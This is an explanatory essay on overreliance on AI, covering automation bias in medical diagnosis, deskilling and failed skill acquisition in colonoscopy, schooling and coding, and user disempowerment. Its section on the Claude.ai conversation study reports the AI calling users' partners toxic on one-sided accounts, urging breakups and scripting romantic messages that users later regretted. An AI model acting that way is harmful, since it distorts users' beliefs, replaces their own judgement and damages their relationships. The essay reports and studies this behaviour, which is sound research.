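Doctors are also vulnerable to bad advice, even though they are trained to recognise a wrong diagnosis. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

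Doctors with flawed AI suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free suggestions. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every doctor had both the training and access to AI, the trial doesn't show whether doctors with a flawed AI do worse than doctors without one. As Sánchez points out, it also can't show that the training was useless.

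*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some with the help of an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

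When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The difference could be due to chance, but the second figure shows that many doctors who appear to follow bad advice would have made the same mistake anyway. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

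In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach. They had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing answers from CORA, a system built on Llama 4 Scout that cites passages from medical literature. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Doctors first gave a wrong answer in 171 cases that CORA got right. They switched to its answer in 110 of these and underrelied on it in the other 61. In another 48 cases, the doctors were right at first and CORA was wrong, and they overrelied on it in 17 by giving up their correct answer. The two failure rates were almost the same, at about 36% and 35%, but underreliance was more common because there were more cases in which CORA was right and the doctor was wrong. Which error does more harm depends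 on the patients, and these cases were exam-style questions rather than real patients.

When CORA was wrong, doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one of its sources supported its answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. These doctors had to read and rate the sources. Their mistakes don't fit the description of cognitive surrender, because they examined the evidence and were misled by it.

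However, the numbers are small. The researchers also did not randomly vary the quality of the citations, so doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see the citations as supporting it.

How the AI presents its answer may also affect how often people accept a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists different kinds of output from GPT-4. When its diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis matched it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities matched the top one in 63% to 80%. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the gap.

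The largest effects come from an experiment that used no real AI. Sánchez recounts that 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

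In a smaller study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British screening readers missed cancers because the AI had not flagged them. Of the cancers the AI did not flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. Checking everything the AI flagged would not have prevented these misses.

It isn't clear how much of this is specific to machines. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be how people normally respond to advice when they are unsure.

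Most of these studies used written or simulated cases, but wrong machine readings have also affected treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites research in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

AI can help doctors overall even when some of its advice is wrong. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. The results for open-ended diagnosis are mixed. An early trial found no significant benefit from GPT-4. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), later trials found that AI improved doctors' treatment decisions and diagnoses, but doctors working with AI did not always do better than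 the AI alone.

Sánchez suggests that ease of checking explains the difference. A radiologist can look at a spot that the AI has marked on a mammogram, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, overreliance will be most common on questions that people can't easily answer themselves, which is where AI appears most useful.

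### Members of the public who ask about their health

Patients face the same problem with less medical knowledge. The best-known test is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

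*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given medical scenarios directly, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people did no better than the control group.

Overreliance doesn't explain most of that gap. Users often left out important details, and sometimes a model named the right condition but the user didn't include it in their final answer. The second problem is closer to underreliance. A user who received both right and wrong suggestions had to choose between them without the knowledge to do so.

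The study also shows why a published accuracy score is a poor substitute for *p*. The models' score of 94.9% is well above the 86% threshold in the earlier example, but it comes from complete, well-written cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that such tests skip the stage at which a doctor draws out the patient's main concern and turns the story into something a diagnosis can start from. When a person types "my stomach hurts", the accuracy of the answer is unknown and probably lower.

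Newer systems try to fill this gap by asking the questions themselves. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents that guide people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. It was offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe, and the agents' users more often said they felt prepared. The study did not test whether people noticed wrong advice. Feeling prepared is weak evidence that the advice was right, since Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when using a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

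### Whether newer models change the results

The language models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. Shaw and Nave, the trial in Pakistan, Cusacovich and colleagues, and Bean and colleagues all used GPT-4o, and Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on many medical questions, but progress has been uneven. Chanda and colleagues tested models on case reports published after the models' training data ended. Without access to medical literature, GPT-5 was right 77.1% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 51.3%. By contrast, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models in 2025 and found that the newer ones were no better overall; the best was right 78% of the time.

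Better models raise *p*, but they don't necessarily make people better at spotting the remaining errors. Chanda and colleagues tested GPT-5 only without doctors, and the doctors in their study saw answers from Llama 4 Scout. None of these trials compares the same people's responses to older and newer models, so it is unknown whether people would accept a larger or smaller share of a newer model's mistakes. A larger share seems more likely, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

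That wouldn't necessarily leave them worse off. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, so they end up with wrong answers to 10% of their questions. If they switch to an AI that is wrong 2% of the time and catch none of its errors, that falls to 2%. They overrely every time the new AI errs, but they have a fifth as many wrong answers. Switching would leave them worse off only if the new AI's errors were, on average, more than five times as harmful as the ones they used to miss, for example because it failed mainly on rare and dangerous conditions.

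## Losing a skill and never acquiring one

Someone who relies on a very accurate AI system may get few wrong answers and still become less able to do the work without it, or never learn to do it. Deskilling is the decline of an ability a person already had, because they practise it less. For example, a translator who has had AI draft every contract for five years may now struggle to draft one alone. Failure to acquire a skill means never building the ability, because AI did the work the person would have learned from. A trainee who joined the translator's agency last year and has only corrected AI drafts may never have learned to write one.

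The translator is probably in the better position. She remembers what a good draft involves and can practise until she produces one again, while the trainee may not know what is missing.

A temporary drop in effort is easy to mistake for a skill that was lost or never acquired. People who have just lost a convenient source of help may try less hard for a while, although their ability hasn't changed. For example, a driver whose satellite navigation fails may give up on the paper map after a minute but read it well the next morning.

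### What a study has to measure

Work that people produce with AI is weak evidence of any of these effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines K₀ as what a person can do without AI at the start and K₁ as what they can do without it after a period of use. The change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. Ideally, K₁ also covers retention (what the person can still do after a delay) and transfer (what they can do with unfamiliar problems).

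Deskilling is a negative ΔK in someone who was already competent. A heavier workload or harder cases can also lower performance, so to attribute a negative ΔK to AI, researchers need to compare these people with a similar group who carried on without it.

Learners who use AI can improve and still fail to acquire skill they would have gained without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which players without AI raised their reward rate by 1.95 between the first and last phases. The gain was 1.66 for players who could buy AI help at a high price and 1.32 for those who could buy it at a low price. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the low-price and no-AI groups passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10).

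| | What happens to unaided ability | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | It falls from an established level | Unaided tests of experienced people before and after a period of AI use, alongside a similar group without AI |
| Failure to acquire a skill | It rises less than it would have, or not at all | Random assignment of learners to practise with or without AI, then an unaided test after a delay |
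| Temporary drop in effort | It stays the same, though scores fall | Scores that recover on a later test, or when correct answers earn money |

### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection, a form of AI, marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

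Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas during colonoscopies in late 2021. Afterwards, doctors used the AI on some dates and worked without it on others. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it. The share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Zhou (2025) reviews these results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

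The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average, so they had certainly acquired the skill, but it is less certain that they lost it. The researchers had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have affected the result. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

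The result is more convincing because the later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often than women, which should have raised detection slightly. When the researchers adjusted for this and other recorded differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI.

The decline did not extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and the number of cancers they found did not change significantly.

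Budzyń and colleagues wrote in their conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", a more cautious phrase than lost skill. Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance was part of the cause. An earlier eye-tracking study suggests a possible mechanism. People watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over shorter distances when AI was marking the screen. Doctors who get used to waiting for a mark may search less thoroughly when they work without AI. That would be more a bad habit than a lost ability, and they might be able to correct it quickly.

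### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The study used the quality measure from Norway's national endoscopy registry, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

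| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors performed much the same throughout. The less experienced ones, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate looked higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed the same.

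In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 patients, half of whom had AI-assisted colonoscopies. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced got better over time, and the others did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that unaided detection had not declined. In *Reply to Henry and East*, they suggest that doctors may even have carried over skills learned from the AI, but they urge caution because the doctors switched between the two kinds of room throughout the study.

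### Why the colonoscopy studies disagree

Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients while the researchers measured their work on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and the last phase covered months of unaided practice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the results could both be right, and the Polish one would reflect something closer to a temporary change in how doctors search.

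The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian study's measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the decline in the Polish study did not include advanced growths. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure could not have detected the change.

The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a serious decline. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some disliked it, partly because of its sound signal, and doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it.

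The Japanese result has a different weakness. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years through experience alone, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. To detect such a loss, the researchers would have needed to compare these doctors with similar ones who never used AI.

The evidence gives some reason to think that experienced doctors can perform worse without AI during a period when they routinely use it, but it doesn't show that the decline lasts. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or a design open to other explanations.

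### Pupils who practise with a chatbot

The evidence on failure to acquire a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to study with or without AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths problems with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. They all then took an exam without AI.

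Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice sessions than pupils without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice sessions, and their exam results showed no detectable harm. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were learning faster than the pupils without AI. The researchers attribute the lower exam scores to pupils relying on the ordinary chatbot for answers instead of learning to find them.

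This fits the definition of failing to acquire a skill, because the pupils were still learning the material and the comparison group learned more of it. The exam doesn't show how long the difference lasted. Fan describes a smaller experiment by Barcaui that tested retention in 120 participants. In a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. A temporary drop in effort is unlikely to explain a gap after six weeks.

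Researchers do not always find a loss. In another experiment that Fan reviews, 117 participants wrote an essay with or without ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the researchers detected no difference between the groups in how much they had learned.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested professionals who needed to learn something new. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

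The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether a person can spot and explain faults in code. According to The Decoder, programmers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand how it works.

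The paper gives the difference as 17%, the same figure as in the maths experiment, but here it means 17 percentage points. That is about 25% of the score of the group without AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of every participant's screen and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |
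| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who had the AI write the code could still learn a great deal if they then studied it. Those who relied on the AI to fix errors were the slowest and learned the least. However, participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions, and each average comes from only a handful of people.

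The experiment shows that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill even when they are good at related work. Most participants had been coding for at least seven years. The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what participants would have known after a month of using the library.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 US adults in total, on what happens immediately after people lose access to AI. Some participants solved a series of problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the solutions, and others worked alone. After roughly ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning and everyone did three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of giving up.

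| Last three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI users did significantly worse in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems each time, but in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance.

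The second experiment gives the best estimate for fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. More weak participants therefore remained in that group, which exaggerated the gap between the groups. In the second, everyone took a short test before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

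A temporary drop in effort is a more likely explanation for these results than deskilling. Adults who learned fractions at school can't lose the ability in ten minutes, and participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just watched AI solve problems in seconds find unaided work more tiring by comparison.

Missed practice may also have contributed. Participants without AI had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they may have remembered the method better. If so, the participants with AI had, on a small scale, failed to acquire or refresh a skill. Researchers could separate the two explanations by paying people for correct answers or testing them again the next day. Liu and colleagues did neither, and they acknowledge that they don't know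 whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

In the second experiment, the drop was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last three problems, compared with 76% for those who said they mainly asked for hints or clarification. People who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for participants who never had one. Both groups had worked alone, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

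### Years of practice with AI available

Hour-long experiments can't show the effects of using AI for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site did not record who used AI, so Yao looked for patterns in practice records that suggest AI use: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections after an error.

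After the release of ChatGPT, ordinary users whose practice showed more signs of AI use gained less in the site's skill rating. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 points less, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. The relationship was not significant among users who had reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person.

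At one of these contests, the relationship was reversed. Among competitors who started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise more effectively, and that mainly the second group gets into a contest without AI.

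This account is plausible, but the data support it only loosely. Practice habits did not begin to change when ChatGPT appeared, and they changed most on fairly hard problems rather than the easy ones that AI was most likely to solve at the first attempt, so the pattern may partly reflect something other than AI. The site could not enforce its ban on AI in rated contests, so even the ratings may not measure unaided skill. If AI is responsible, ordinary users failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one, since they improved more slowly but did not get worse.

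*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the study of an online maths platform, measured retention more directly. Fan reports that it covers 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores on later tests of the material fell when the tests were supervised and rose when they were not. Both changes would be expected if students were learning less and using AI to hide it. Rismanchian, who worked on the study, told FutureEd that the same thing may be happening in writing and science.

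Fan argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skills across the population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't test what users can do without AI. The experiments that do test this have at most about a thousand participants.

### People who keep what they learned with AI

Some workers improve with AI and stay better after they lose access to it. Autor and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patent lawyers to have either access to an AI drafting tool or no access for three months. According to The Signal, the study involved 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* records a plan for outside raters to score the work without knowing who had used AI.

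In a final task without AI, lawyers who had used the tool outperformed those who had not by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average lawyer from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile. The benefit went mainly to senior lawyers, who gained 0.45 standard deviations. Yao reports that junior lawyers did not gain on average, although more of them did well or badly than in the comparison group. When juniors had the AI, their work had matched the seniors', so a supervising partner could not have told from the drafts which juniors were learning.

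Customer-service workers also kept some of their gains. The Slow Panic describes a study of 5,172 agents whose productivity rose by about 15% when an AI system suggested replies. During outages, agents who had used the system still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. Seeing good replies many times a day may have taught them what to write.

Fan reviews a supervised experiment with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage as soon as they had to work without it. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and gave advice, and they improved by almost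 one standard deviation on average.

These people mostly did the work themselves and used AI for explanations, examples or criticism. Fan points out that no experiment has directly tested whether AI helps people learn as long as they do the thinking. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different AI tools, but never to different ways of thinking. Judging by the patent lawyers, prior expertise also seems to matter, perhaps because senior lawyers can tell which of the AI's ideas are worth remembering.

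### When losing a skill is a harm

People have often given up skills without regretting it. Few accountants can still work out a square root by hand, and their clients are no worse off. Defenders of AI argue that the same will be true of skills lost to AI. They say the important thing is what a person can do with the tools they normally have, and that time spent maintaining an obsolete skill could be put to better use. The calculator is their best example, since classroom studies found that pupils who used one got better at solving problems.

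The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another visitor recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for other people, so it is part of his mind. On this view, a person who always has an AI system at hand may not have lost a skill, because part of their mind is now outside their head.

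AI fits the example only partly. Otto always carries his notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains, and many people use the chatbot on their phone in the same way. But Otto accepted each fact before he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was necessary, but it explains why his trust seems reasonable. A chatbot user receives new answers that they have never judged, from a system that its developer can change or withdraw at any time. If the theory is correct, losing access is also more serious, because Otto would lose part of his mind if he lost his notebook.

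The most obvious objection to relying on a tool is that people may lose access to it. The US Navy stopped training its officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. The Naval Academy began teaching the skill again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable the satellites. Most sailors will never need it, but it could be vital on a warship that loses its position. An individual who delegates tasks to AI can lose access for more ordinary reasons, such as an outage, a price rise or a job interview that doesn't allow AI.

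Even so, the occasional loss of a tool doesn't always justify keeping the old skill. A meta-analysis that Zhou cites combined 44 randomised trials and found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose the Polish figures are also right, and doctors who use AI routinely find 6 points less without it. If a hospital uses AI in a share *p* of its colonoscopies, the gain and the loss balance when

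8*p* = 6(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 6/14, or about 43%. A hospital that uses AI more often than that will find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors lose some of their skill.

But the 8-point gain may be an overestimate. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors in some trials did worse without AI because they had become used to it, which would make the AI look better than it was. If that explained 6 of the 8 points, the gain would be 2 points and the hospital would have to use AI in 75% of cases to break even. The average also doesn't show that the harm falls on patients examined without AI, each of whom faces a higher risk of a missed growth and probably doesn't know it.

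A second objection is that people need some skills to judge what a tool produces. A calculator gives the right answer almost every time, and most errors come from pressing the wrong key. AI systems make mistakes of their own, and a person may need the skill they have stopped practising to notice them. Yao accepts that losing routine skills would look harmless if AI were always available and reliable, but argues that the trouble comes with tasks on which it is neither. This makes the programmers' results worrying, because the group with AI fell furthest behind the other group at finding errors in code. How far lost skill prevents people from supervising AI is a further question, but someone who never learned a skill is less able to check the AI's work.

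Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, where a machine can do the sums but a pupil who doesn't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. An adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions usually still knows what a fraction is, so the same gap does less harm. This is a reason to be more careful with learners than with experienced workers.

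People may also value a skill for its own sake. A man who writes to his grandmother in Polish could get better letters from an AI system, but if he lets it write them all, he may eventually be unable to talk to her on the phone, and better letters would not make up for that. So whether losing a skill harms someone depends partly on why they wanted it. The translator can take that into account when she decides to stop drafting contracts by hand, but her trainee has to decide without knowing what it is like to be able to draft one.

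## Giving up judgement about what matters

A translator who lets AI draft her contract translations loses practice at drafting, but she may still decide whether a clumsy literal phrase serves her client better than a smooth one. To decide that, she has to judge what matters in the contract and whether the draft is good enough.

People can lose skill and judgement separately. Suppose a woman who writes excellent letters asks an AI system what to do about a brother who missed their father's funeral. It advises her to cut off contact, and she writes a moving letter doing so. She has kept her skill but let the AI decide what the letter should say. A man who can no longer compose a letter after a stroke may still know what he wants to tell his brother. An AI that turns his notes into a letter replaces the skill he has lost and leaves the judgement to him.

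The woman could have torn up the letter, but, as Ru argues, having the final say doesn't guarantee control. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may also lose any moral connection to the result while keeping nominal authority over the decision.

Researchers can measure a lost skill with an exam, but they have no answer key for whether a woman should have forgiven her brother. They can still ask whether a decision reflects what the person cares about.

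### Three ways a conversation can disempower someone

The main evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. In the paper, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions go against their values. Values here means lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

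One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince them that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really hold that view. Or they might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but have the AI write a public comment that misstates their position.

By this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see their situation accurately, judge it or act on their values. Deferring to someone else isn't necessarily disempowering either.

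A chat transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates potential for disempowerment, but causes no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interests.

A smaller model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Occasionally asking for the AI's opinion on a question of values would count as mild, while systematically handing over moral decisions ("I only trust your ethical guidance") would count as severe. In a test sample, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

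Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations.

Moderate or severe potential was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks for advice on a marriage.

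In the severe cases about relationships, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". The AI had heard only one side, but it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without asking what they considered acceptable in a relationship. Users rarely objected, and some ended relationships based on the AI's verdicts.

Other users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. They came back with the other person's reply and asked for the next message. These users delegated more than someone who has an AI word an apology, because the AI also decided what they should want from the other person.

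### Potential harm, actual harm and user approval

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted a message or acted on a false belief. To see which conversations people liked, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated.

| | Conversations with signs of actual harm | Ratings when there was potential for harm | Ratings when there were signs of actual harm |
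|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements not the user's own | None detected | Above average | Below average |
| Actions against the user's values | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

These percentages correspond to roughly 700 and 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. Some of these users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI wrote or coached, and regretted it immediately. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Several said the messages led to arguments, rejection or being blocked.

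The true figures are probably higher, because the method detects harm only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Value judgements that aren't the user's own are especially hard to detect, since a person who has absorbed the AI's view may sincerely believe they always held it. The researchers found no such cases in the December sample, though the table shows some among the rated conversations.

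The ratings show that user satisfaction is a poor warning sign. People liked conversations in which the AI gave firm verdicts and complete scripts, and gave lower ratings when there were signs of regret. But people who had come to hold false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Risky topics also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too. The researchers could not identify the cause. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models could also have contributed by making fewer simple mistakes.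 If fewer people leave a rating to complain about a wrong answer, personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

The study covers only Claude, and about 60% of the December conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. It also examined each conversation separately, so it might not distinguish someone who asks "am I wrong?" once, perhaps to test a view he has already thought through, from someone who asks every evening and may have stopped forming views of his own.

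### Moral deskilling

Repeatedly leaving such decisions to AI could also make people worse at them. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green defines moral deskilling as losing the ability to make moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015). In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, she compares it to the way automation devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character. She also argues that technology could strengthen those skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing it in that direction.

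A manager who decides every December which staff have to work over Christmas learns to notice that one employee never asks for the day off but has a sick parent, and that another is always the first to ask. If an AI system draws up the rota, she loses that practice. She may be less likely to notice the same things when she has to decide whom to make redundant.

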